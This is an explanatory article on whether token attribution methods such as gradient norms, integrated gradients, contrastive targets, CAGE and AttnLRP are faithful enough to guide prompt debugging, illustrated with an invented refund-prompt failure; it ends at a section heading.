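# Are token attribution methods faithful enough to guide prompt debugging in language models?

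## What attribution scores are and what debugging a prompt asks of them

Token attribution methods explain a single output of a language model by giving each part of the input text a number, called an attribution score or salience, for how much that part influenced the output. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the text, with darker shading for higher scores. Many of the methods come from work on smaller models with simpler tasks, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. People who write prompts, the instructions and examples that steer a language model, now use the scores for prompt debugging, to decide which part of a failing prompt to change. Whether the scores are good enough for this depends on what they measure and what the person fixing the prompt needs to know.

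### From a prompt to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps for the transformer, the standard design. The model first looks up a list of numbers, an embedding, for each token. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier positions in the text, a feed-forward block transforms the result, and both blocks add their output to what was there before. After the last layer,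 a matrix multiplication turns the numbers at the final position into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

P(w) = exp(logit of w) / sum of exp(logit of v) over all tokens v

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the gap between their logits. If the gap is 1, the token with the higher logit is about 2.7 (e¹) times as likely as the other.

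An attribution method takes one number the model computes, called the target, and returns a score for each input token. The target might be the logit of the token the model produced. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the result as a division of credit or blame for a prediction and argue that no method can make this division without assumptions. For instance, a method needs a definition of what it means for a token to be absent and an alternative input to compare with the real one. Two methods can therefore give different scores for the same output even when both are calculated correctly.

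Sarpong and Commey also distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is the change in output when someone intervenes on the input. Most attribution scores do not measure this effect, and they support causal conclusions only under further assumptions. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes describe a simple check. If a method gives "France" a high score when the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", students can replace "France" with "Italy" and see whether the output becomes "Rome".

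*Noiser* (2025), which proposes a new method, groups most existing methods into three families. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the target is to tiny changes in each token's embedding. Attention methods measure a token's importance by the weight that attention blocks give it when combining information from different tokens. Perturbation methods remove or alter tokens, rerun the model and measure how much the target changes.

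### A refund prompt that fails

Consider an invented example. A shop uses a language model to answer customers, and its prompt has five parts.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Role line | You are a customer-service assistant for an online shop. |
| Rule | Refunds end 30 days after purchase. |
| Tone line | Be brief and friendly. |
| Worked example | A customer asks for a refund on day 45. Correct answer: Yes. |
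| Customer's question | I bought this 40 days ago. Can I have a refund? |

The model answers "Yes" when it should answer "No". The worked example contradicts the rule, perhaps because someone wrote it under an older policy. The fault is easy to spot in a five-line prompt, but prompts in real use can run to thousands of tokens, and the person debugging one may not have written it. Suppose the logit of "Yes" is 1 higher than the logit of "No". A fix has to reverse that gap for this customer without making the model refuse the customer who writes on day 10.

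*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested how a single wrong example in a prompt affects accuracy. Four small open models were given tasks whose rule could be inferred only from the examples, such as which arithmetic operation was in use, and one example was then corrupted. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58, and it still fell when the prompt included seven correct examples alongside the wrong one. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, 81% of its wrong answers followed the corrupted example.

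Those tasks contained no written rule, but the refund prompt contains one. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) is a closer match because it pairs an explicit rule about the meaning of a word with one sentence that uses the word. It finds that the model's behaviour depends on how the two relate. Nobody can tell from the text of the refund prompt alone which line will determine the model's behaviour, and attribution scores are meant to provide that information.

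### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the worked example led the model to answer "Yes", but the heat-map for that answer shades the 30-day rule darkest. The map is wrong, even though it looks sensible because a human clerk would consult that rule.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction. Attribution scores are faithful to the extent that they match what drives the output.

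Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation. Anyone who already knew what drove the output would not need one. Comparing the scores with human annotations does not help either. Sarpong and Commey point out that a heat-map can match the annotators' passages perfectly while the model relies on something else. If the shop's staff are asked to mark the line that matters, they will mark the 30-day rule, so a method that highlights the rule would get a perfect score despite giving the wrong diagnosis.

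They are equally critical of a pass-or-fail standard. An explanation approximates the model's process, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which it goes wrong. They ask instead when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful, which might be true for one model, task or kind of input but not another. They leave measuring this to later work.

### Three demands: ranking, prediction and repair

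For prompt debugging, "sufficiently faithful" can mean three things of increasing difficulty.

The least demanding requirement is that the scores rank the parts of a prompt better than chance. A random ordering of the five parts of the refund prompt puts the worked example first one time in five. A method that put it first three times in five, over many similar failures, would save some reading.

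Prediction is a more demanding use, because the scores have to show what removing a part of the prompt does. If the worked example has a score of 1.5 on the logit scale, cutting it should move the gap between "Yes" and "No" from 1 to about −0.5, and the answer should change.

The shop cares about repair, so the scores have to point to an edit that fixes the failure on new inputs. Customers on days 31 and 60 should get "No", and the customer on day 10 should still get "Yes".

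Good ranking does not guarantee good prediction, partly because some scores have no sign. A common gradient score is the length of a vector, which is never negative. It could correctly rank the 30-day rule near the top, because the rule strongly affects the answer. But the score would not show that the rule pushes towards "No", and that deleting it would therefore make the failure worse.

Parts of a prompt also interact, and their scores may not show how. Suppose the refund prompt has a second faulty example, with a refund granted on day 50, and the output counts as 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". SHAP, a perturbation method, averages the effect of adding a part over the possible combinations of the other parts. If either example is enough to produce "Yes", adding one raises the output by 1 when the other is missing and by 0 when it is present, so each gets a score of ½. If the model outputs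 "Yes" only when both examples are present, the two effects are reversed and each score is still ½. SHAP correctly ranks the examples above the role line and the tone line in both cases, but deleting one example changes the answer only in the second.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much broader result of this kind, which covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on a reference input. Linear means that when a model sums separate contributions from its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a widely used gradient method, have both properties. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, a user with only these scores cannot be sure of beating random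 guesses about how the output responds when one input changes. A positive score does not guarantee that increasing the input increases the output, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the input is irrelevant.

The theorem is a worst-case result about small changes to numerical inputs, not about deleting sentences. It rules out a guarantee, but an attribution method could still work well on a particular model, which someone would have to establish by experiment. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of querying the model many times, which takes little compute for a prompt with five parts.

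A score can accurately predict the effect of deleting part of a prompt without showing how to fix the prompt. The customer's "40 days ago" may have a high score, and deleting it may change the answer, but the shop cannot edit its customers' messages. Deleting the worked example might correct the answer for day 40 but also remove the only demonstration of a one-word reply. The best edit may be somewhere else, such as a firmer wording of the rule. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes a similar point about edits to a model's internal components. Researchers often confirm that they have located a piece of knowledge by editing that location and watching the behaviour change. That change does not show that the edit was necessary, or that the location was the best one to edit.

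Work on real failures also shows a gap between prediction and repair. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied errors that small Qwen3 models made on four benchmarks. They scored input tokens by their contribution to the gap in logits between the wrong token and a correct alternative. On average, masking about two of the top-scored tokens was enough to turn the model away from the wrong token, which is good evidence that the scores identified tokens that affect the output. Tan and colleagues suggest that prompt writers could use the heat-maps to choose which segments to refine, but masking two tokens in one prompt does not show how to rewrite the prompt so that it also works on other inputs.

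Their most common failure pattern is also a problem for that suggestion. In most of the failures they could explain, the model had given too little weight to a relevant token. One model used a comma despite an instruction to avoid them, and the word "commas" had not counted against that choice. In such a case, the line that needs strengthening may have a low score, and an editor who starts with the highest-scoring text would then overlook it. Also, under a strict selection rule, only 17% to 41% of the errors on each benchmark yielded a pair of wrong and right tokens that the method could use, and a substantial share of the mathematical errors remained unexplained.

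Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, would set an even higher standard for repair. They want researchers to carry out the action that an explanation suggests, show that it generalises without damaging other abilities, and compare it with simpler alternatives. In prompt debugging, the obvious alternative is to have a person reread the prompt without a heat map.

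That comparison matters because a repair can succeed even when the scores are worthless. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, even though the highlights reflect nothing about how the model works. Similarly, a wrong heat-map might prompt someone to reread the refund prompt and notice "day 45".

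### Whether an unfaithful map is better than none

Researchers disagree about how to use attribution scores in practice. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), who built a heat-map tool for prompt writers, concede in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* that most attribution methods do not causally predict a model's behaviour. They still consider the scores useful heuristics, because the scores direct attention to what is likely to matter. In their view, a bad hint does little harm, since the user edits the prompt, runs it again and sees the result.

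In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation methods, 70.6% of whom had used feature attribution. About three-quarters said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. But 23.5% had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond.

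By contrast, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a plausible but unfaithful explanation for it. They call this possibly the worst case, because the judge believes the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that in high-stakes settings a fluent, unfaithful explanation may mislead more than no explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) provides some experimental support. The better an explanation convinced people that an answer was correct, the worse they became at detecting wrong answers. Both 2026 papers concern prose explanations written by a model. A heat-map makes no argument and probably persuades less, so the finding only partly applies to it.

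Much of the disagreement is about whether rerunning the prompt would reveal an error in the map. A single rerun is a weak check because even trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can alter a model's output, as Herrewijnen and colleagues mention. An engineer whose map wrongly shades the 30-day rule might reword it, see "No" for day 40 and conclude that the rule was at fault. The bad example would still be in the prompt when a customer writes on day 44. Rerunning the prompt on a few dozen invented customers is much more likely to reveal a wrong hint before it does any harm, which strengthens the case for using salience as a heuristic.

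## Choosing the output to explain and the units to score

Attribution scores depend on the chosen target. For the refund failure, an engineer could pick the logit of "Yes", the probability of the whole reply, or the margin by which "Yes" beat "No", and each choice can put a different line of the prompt at the top of the heat map. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) presents separate gradient methods for the logit of one token, the full distribution over possible next tokens, and the model's uncertainty. On two benchmarks that test scores by removing tokens, the distribution and uncertainty versions beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. But they aren't necessarily right for debugging, because a shop that wants to know why the model promised a refund learns little from an explanation of why the model was confident.

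### "Why Yes?" and "why Yes rather than No?"

The simplest output to explain is the logit of the token the model produced. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows the weakness of this choice with an example from GPT-2, which completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Standard methods usually give the highest score to "from", the word just before the prediction. That word helps explain why the model predicts a verb ending in "-ing", but not why it predicts "barking" rather than "walking".

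Yin and Neubig therefore proposed a contrastive target, which compares the model's token with a chosen alternative. When they compared "barking" with "crying", the high score went to "dog". When they compared it with "walking", it went to "stop". In debugging, the comparison is between the wrong token and the wanted one:

Δ = logit of wrong token − logit of wanted token = ln(P(wrong) / P(wanted))

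The two forms are equal because the softmax denominator cancels. Suppose the refund model can begin its reply only with "Yes" or "No", and P(Yes) = 0.80. Then Δ = ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39. (The gap of 1 in the earlier version of the example corresponds to P(Yes) = 0.73.)

The table below gives invented leave-one-out scores. Each number is how much the target falls when the engineer deletes one line and keeps the rest, so a negative number means the target rises.

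| Deleted line | Target: "Yes" logit | Target: "No" logit | Target: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone line | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Worked example | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| Rule | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.9 |

For "why Yes?", the tone line scores highest because "Be brief" raises the logits of both short answers. Deleting it would change nothing here, though, because the gap between the two logits would stay the same. For "why Yes rather than No?", the tone line scores zero and the worked example scores highest. Deleting the example lowers Δ from 1.39 to −0.51 and P(Yes) from 0.80 to about 0.38. The rule's score changes from positive to negative because the rule raises the "Yes" logit slightly but the "No" logit more, so it works against the error.

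Yin and Neubig tested contrastive scores on sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, where they could specify in advance which word should decide the prediction. Contrastive scores identified that word more reliably than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage also tended to grow with the distance between that word and the prediction, which is encouraging for prompts that state rules long before the answer. However, the test compares scores with what people expect to matter, so it mostly measures plausibility.

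Their user study is less encouraging. Ten graduate students guessed which of two tokens GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with one gradient method and 65.6% with its contrastive version. On the half of the examples where the model was wrong, their accuracy with the contrastive version was 52.3%, barely above chance. Those are the cases that matter in debugging, although an engineer, unlike the students, knows which outputs are wrong.

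In a longer reply, the engineer also has to locate the error. If the model writes "Thanks for getting in touch! Yes, you can", the token to contrast is "Yes", with the greeting kept before it. Tan and colleagues chose the earliest token at which a response went off course. Their strict selection rule accepted an alternative only if substituting it put the model back on course. They acknowledge that a single-token contrast does not suit errors that build up over several steps.

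### Scoring a whole reply with the words held fixed

To explain a whole reply, a method can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log P(reply | prompt) = sum over t of log P(token t | prompt, reply tokens before t)

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum as its target. It measures how much the sum changes when end-of-sequence markers replace the prompt tokens under study, then divides the change among those tokens. Tokens with a positive share supported the reply, and those with a negative share opposed it.

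The sum covers everything about the reply, including its style. Suppose the model writes "Yes! Happy to refund you." Deleting the worked example lowers the log-probability of "Yes" by about 0.75. Deleting the tone line might lower each of the six later tokens by 0.3, or 1.8 in total. The tone line would then rank first, although it had no part in the decision to refund. Liang and colleagues' formula lets the user restrict the sum to chosen positions, which would help here. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) takes the mean over tokens instead, which makes long and short stretches of output comparable but still mixes the decision with the style.

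These calculations rely on teacher forcing. The software appends a stored reply to the prompt, runs the model over the combined text and records the probability of each reply token given the tokens before it. Because the model generates nothing new, one pass can score a reply of any length, including one the model never wrote. In Tenney and colleagues' prompt-debugging tool, a user can supply the wanted answer and see which parts of the prompt would support it. Unlike a contrastive target, this doesn't show whether those parts favor the wanted answer over another, because text that supports "No" may support "Yes" just as strongly.

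Teacher forcing explains one fixed reply, but a deployed model may sample a different one each time. If the engineer deletes the worked example, the scores show that the old reply became less likely. They don't show whether the model would now refuse the refund, ask for a receipt or grant the refund in other words. This hardly matters for a one-word answer, because a single pass gives the exact probabilities of "Yes" and "No". It matters much more when the decision comes late in the reply and different wording can lead to it.

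The alternative is to generate many new replies with and without the line and count the refunds. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires this kind of resampling. According to Wei and colleagues, teacher forcing explains the particular text a user saw, while resampling measures effects across the range of texts the model might write. They chose teacher forcing partly because resampling takes far more computation. The shop could reasonably use teacher forcing to pick a suspect line, then resampling to check whether removing it changes how often customers get the wrong answer.

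### Grouping tokens into parts that someone can edit

People rarely edit a prompt one token at a time, so most tools combine token scores into scores for larger segments. Tenney and colleagues' tool can group tokens into words, sentences, lines, paragraphs or units that the user defines with a search pattern. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) score only sentences in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, because they consider a token ambiguous by itself and a sentence the smallest unit that expresses a complete thought. They train a separate model on a language model's prompts and replies, then use it to score prompt sentences against a chosen output sentence. This works for commercial models that reveal only their text, but the scores reflect observed patterns and don't measure causes.

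A sentence can still be too small a unit to score. In one of Tenney and colleagues' case studies, a menu assistant recommends a quiche to a customer who can't eat eggs. The heat map strongly highlights the "Analysis" line of a worked example about onion soup. That line is correct, but the next line mistakenly recommends the soup to someone who dislikes onions. The developer finds the mistake by reading on. Scoring each worked example as one segment would have included the faulty line in the highlighted text.

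The method of combining scores also matters. Tenney and colleagues add them. Suppose the shop's prompt also contains a 200-token delivery policy in which every token scores 0.01, and a 16-token worked example in which "Yes" scores 0.9 and the other 15 tokens score 0.04 each.

| Segment | Tokens | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery policy | 200 | 2.0 | 0.010 |
| Worked example | 16 | 1.5 | 0.094 |

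The policy ranks first by sum, although every token in it has a negligible score, while the worked example ranks first by mean, by a factor of nine. But averaging has the opposite bias, toward short segments. If a single word in the policy scored 1.8 and the other 199 tokens scored zero, the policy's mean would be 0.009, and a two-token heading with a mean of 0.05 would outrank it.

Whether to sum or average token scores across a segment depends on the scores. Liang and colleagues' signed scores add up to a measured change in log-probability, so a segment's sum is its share of that change, and averaging would lose this meaning. Scores that are never negative, such as the length of a gradient vector, are riskier to sum because every token contributes something and noise accumulates with length. With signed scores, a segment with strong support in one phrase and strong opposition in another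 can sum to zero and look irrelevant. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that summing can make long segments look more important, but they found no major problem in their case studies. Those prompts consisted mostly of short lines, so the finding may not hold for prompts with long policy documents. An engineer can avoid the choice by deleting a whole segment and measuring the change directly.

### When the model reasons before it answers

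Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, and the answer depends heavily on that text. Suppose the refund model writes "The example grants a refund on day 45. Day 40 is earlier, so this customer qualifies," and then "Yes". With teacher forcing, the reasoning stays in place when the engineer deletes the worked example, and "Yes" remains very likely. The worked example gets a score near zero even though the reasoning came from it. The score is accurate about direct influence, but the shop can edit only the prompt, so it also needs to know how the example affects the answer through the reasoning.

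*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-8B, using a task that requires finding several key items scattered through a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution for the final answer rose from about 80% to over 90%. The top-scoring tenth of the input contained 26% of the key input tokens when the model answered directly, but fewer than 10% when it reasoned first. The model answered correctly in both conditions, so wrong answers cannot explain the drop.

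Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with CAGE, a procedure that traces influence back through the generated text. It works on top of any ordinary attribution method:

1. Score every generated sentence against all the text before it, including earlier generated sentences.
2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide each sentence's scores by their total, so that they sum to 1.
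4. Wherever credit falls on a generated sentence, pass it back to that sentence's own sources, and repeat until all the credit rests on the prompt.
5. If the target has several sentences, add their results.

If A is the table of normalised scores, step 4 amounts to computing A + A² + A³ + …, where each power covers paths with one more link. The series ends because text can depend only on what came before it. Here is an invented table for the refund reply:

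| Generated text | Rule | Worked example | Question | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: "The example grants a refund on day 45." | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Step 2: "Day 40 is earlier, so this customer qualifies." | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | – |
| Answer: "Yes" | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The worked example's direct score for the answer is zero. CAGE traces the path from the answer to step 2, then to step 1, then to the worked example, and multiplies the scores along it to get 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.50. The same procedure gives the question 0.34 and the rule 0.15, so the worked example ranks highest.

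Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scoring on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models, using five underlying attribution methods. They removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE did better in every comparison. The average gain was 11% on a question-answering dataset and a fact-listing task, and 16% on arithmetic problems, with a maximum of 37%. The abstract reports a larger average gain of up to 40%, but this is for how evenly the credit covers the sentences needed to solve an arithmetic problem. Scores on that measure depend on agreement with a human view of what is relevant, so the 11% and 16% are better evidence of faithfulness.

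For debugging, the main drawback of CAGE is step 2, which sets negative scores to zero. A rule that made the wrong answer less likely has a negative score, so the engineer can't tell it from a rule that had no effect. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative scores, but signs flipped along the chain and some values exploded. Step 3 also discards information, because a sentence that barely depends on earlier text passes back as much credit as one that depends on it heavily.

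Pan and colleagues object that CAGE requires too much computation for long texts and works only on whole sentences. Their own method, FlashTrace, first attributes the answer, then attributes a new, weighted target made up of the reasoning tokens that received credit. One extra step was usually enough. For a 5,000-token target, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took more than 38 minutes. FlashTrace has no negative scores either.

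Liang and colleagues keep the signs of the scores by including the reasoning in the target. The worked example strongly affects the probability of step 1, so their method can credit it there without any tracing. On Qwen3-8B, their scores beat FlashTrace's on 10 of 13 tasks in a test that masks high-scoring tokens and rescores the stored response. But the target is now everything the model wrote, and many sentences in a long chain of reasoning have nothing to do with the error.

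An engineer could also move the target to the place where the reasoning went wrong, as Tan and colleagues do for ordinary output. In the refund reply, that is step 1, where the model turned to the example instead of the rule. The engineer could contrast the first word that commits the model to the example with a word that leads to the rule. No reasoning comes between the prompt and that point, so even a direct score can identify the faulty line. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that early steps are worth checking. Across four reasoning models, the prompt's influence was high at the start of the output, fell as the reasoning developed and rose again past the middle, possibly because the models were checking their answers against the question.

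## Scores from gradients and relevance propagation

With a target chosen, such as the gap Δ between the logits of "Yes" and "No", the cheapest scores come from calculus. Every step from the token embeddings to the logits is arithmetic that software can differentiate. The gradient of the target y with respect to the embedding x_i of token i is a list of slopes, one for each number in the embedding:

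g_i = ∂y / ∂x_i

If one slope is 0.6, raising the matching number by 0.001 raises the target by about 0.0006.

Software computes these slopes by backpropagation, the procedure also used to train models. A forward pass computes the target, and then a single backward pass works layer by layer from the target to the embeddings, giving the gradients for every token in the prompt.

The procedure needs the model's weights, so the shop can't compute any of these scores if it rents a commercial model that returns only text. It could compute them on an open model instead, but the scores would describe that model, which may fail for different reasons.

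### Two scores from one backward pass

A heat map needs one number per token, and there are two common ways to get it from the gradient. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector:

‖g_i‖ = square root of the sum of its squared entries

Liu and colleagues prove that the norm of the gradient with respect to a token's embedding equals the largest change in the target, per unit of distance, that a tiny shift in that embedding can cause.

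Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

g_i · x_i

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) calls this a local, first-order score. Shrinking the embedding by 1% lowers the target by about 1% of the score. The score therefore estimates how much the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the slopes stayed constant.

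Here are invented numbers for three words in the refund prompt, with embeddings of length two and Δ as the target:

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Gradient norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "45" (worked example) | (2, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| "30" (rule) | (1, 2) | (−0.9, −1.2) | 1.50 | −3.3 |
| "friendly" (tone line) | (2, −1) | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.67 | 0.0 |

The gradient norm ranks "30" first, but only gradient times input shows whether its effect on Δ is positive or negative. Gradient times input scores "friendly" zero because scaling that embedding up or down has no effect on Δ, although moving it in other directions would change Δ.

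The two scores also behave differently with a contrastive target. Gradient times input for Δ equals the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". Gradient norms can't be subtracted this way, so the software has to run the backward pass from Δ itself.

Both scores are fast enough to compute for a tool that redraws its heat map after every edit. On one graphics card, Liu and colleagues timed an example at 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 for the backward pass. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compared methods on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. Plain gradients and gradient times input each took 0.63 seconds per review, while a perturbation method that blanks out one token's internal representation at a time took 45 seconds.

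### Saturation

Gradients give misleading scores when the target has stopped responding to its inputs. Suppose two parts of a prompt each supply one unit of evidence for granting a refund, and one unit is enough:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁ + x₂, 1)

At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the sum is 2 and the output is 1. A tiny change to either input leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. Because of this effect, called saturation, gradient norm and gradient times input are also zero, and the heat map is blank even though the two inputs together raised the output from 0 to 1.

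Two faulty worked examples in the refund prompt could have this effect. The zeros would match the result of deleting one example, which changes nothing, but a reader relying on them would miss that deleting both fixes the answer.

Even in a function with only one input, the gradient can be zero when deleting the input would change the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of min(x, 1) at x = 2. The gradient there is zero, but removing the input by setting x to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

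In a language model, saturation can occur at the final softmax. The slope of a token's probability P with respect to its own logit is P(1 − P), which is 0.16 when P = 0.80 and about 0.01 when P = 0.99. A confident wrong answer therefore produces very small gradients if the target is a probability. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) explains logits instead, partly for this reason. Using a logit or Δ removes this source of saturation, but saturation can still occur inside the model because attention blocks contain their own softmax functions and prompts often repeat an instruction.

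Jantsch and colleagues also mention shattering, a separate problem in which gradients become noisy in deep networks. Two almost identical prompts can then have quite different gradients.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by measuring slopes along a path instead of only at the end. The user chooses a baseline x′ that stands for an absent input. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradients on the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

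IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · average of g_i at x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

In the example with two inputs and a baseline of zero, the path runs through the points (α, α), where the sum is 2α. The slope for each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the input's distance from the baseline, which is 1, gives each input a score of 0.5. The scores add up to 1, the whole rise in the output. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem assumes this property, called completeness.

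Software approximates the average with a fixed number of steps, each needing a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct total, but a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the sum and add steps if it is too far from that total. With only 16 steps, Huang and Chan's runs took 6.45 seconds per review, about ten times as long as gradient times input.

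Text has no obvious baseline, whereas a black picture works well for images. Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero. No token has that embedding, but they argue that zero is a reasonable limit because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. The points along the path aren't text either. The point halfway between zero and the embedding of "refund" is a list of numbers that matches no word, and the model never saw such inputs in training.

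The meaning of the scores also depends on the baseline. Suppose the engineer uses (0, 1) as the baseline in the earlier example, so that the second input is present from the start. The output is already 1 and stays there, so both scores are zero. These scores measure what the first input adds when the second is already present, whereas scores from the zero baseline measure what the two inputs add together. Someone thinking of deleting just one worked example needs the scores from the (0, 1) baseline.

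Suppose the target Δ is 1.39 for the refund prompt and 0.50 when every embedding is zero. The scores then add up to 0.89. The remaining 0.50 is the model's preference for "Yes" at the baseline, which the scores don't attribute to any line of the prompt. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is close to zero, which avoids this problem.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that integrated gradients is the only path-based attribution method that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Their paper, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, gives four sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. These results show that the scores follow consistent rules, but not that they predict the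 effect of editing a prompt.

Experiments give conflicting results on whether the extra passes are worthwhile. Jantsch and colleagues tested attribution methods on Llama-3.1-8B by replacing embeddings with zeros, first for the highest-scoring tokens and then for all the others. On a question-answering dataset, integrated gradients scored 61.6 on their combined measure and gradient times input scored 29.2, while the plain gradient did slightly worse than a random ordering. Integrated gradients also scored higher than gradient times input on their other two datasets.

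Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on six smaller models and two datasets. Integrated gradients, with 20 steps, was clearly better than gradient times input in only one of the 12 model-dataset pairs and clearly worse in about half. They suggest the best method may depend on the model's architecture. An engineer therefore can't assume that integrated gradients, the slower method, gives a better heat map.

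### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backward from the target, but it passes back shares of credit, called relevance, instead of slopes. The relevance starts as the value of the target logit. At each layer, the method divides the relevance R_j of every output j among the inputs that produced it:

R_i = sum over j of (z_ij / sum over k of z_kj) × R_j

Here z_ij is input i's contribution to output j, which is the input's value times its weight. Suppose an output has relevance 4 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, for a total of 2. The inputs then receive relevance 6 and −2. Software adds a tiny constant, ε, to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number too close to zero.

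The shares in the example still add up to 4 because of the conservation property, which keeps total relevance the same from layer to layer. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) contrasts this property with gradients, which can shrink or explode as they pass through many layers.

The formula suits layers that multiply inputs by fixed weights and add them up. Transformers also multiply computed quantities together and rescale them, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that these steps need new rules. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, supplied a set:

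| Operation | What happens to the relevance |
|---|---|
| Multiplication by fixed weights | Inputs share it in proportion to their contributions |
| Activation function on a single number | It passes through unchanged |
| Product of attention weights and values, or of queries and keys | Each factor gets half |
| Softmax inside attention | A linear approximation at the current input divides it |
| Normalisation | It passes through unchanged |

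The rule for products corrects double counting. For example, the product of 2 and 3 is 6. The gradient for the first factor is 3, so gradient times input gives it a score of 3 × 2 = 6. The second factor also gets 6, so the scores add up to 12, twice the output. The rule gives each factor 3 instead, so the scores add up to 6.

AttnLRP's rule for normalisation corrects an opposite error. A normalisation layer divides a vector by a measure of its own size, so doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged. Gradient times input measures how the output responds to scaling the input, so its scores across such a layer add up to almost zero. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant, which prevents the relevance from cancelling out.

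This problem may affect real heat maps. Jantsch and colleagues compared the sum of the gradient-times-input scores with the target logit on 200 factual prompts and reported a normalised gap of 1.01, which is about what a sum close to zero would produce.

AttnLRP doesn't need a separate program for each rule. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the method as gradient times input with a modified gradient. During the backward pass, the software makes three main changes:

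1. It treats the divisor in each normalisation layer as a constant.
2. It halves the slopes at each product.
3. It replaces the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input.

It then multiplies the modified gradient by the embedding as usual. This takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass, and the scores keep their signs.

### The evidence for AttnLRP

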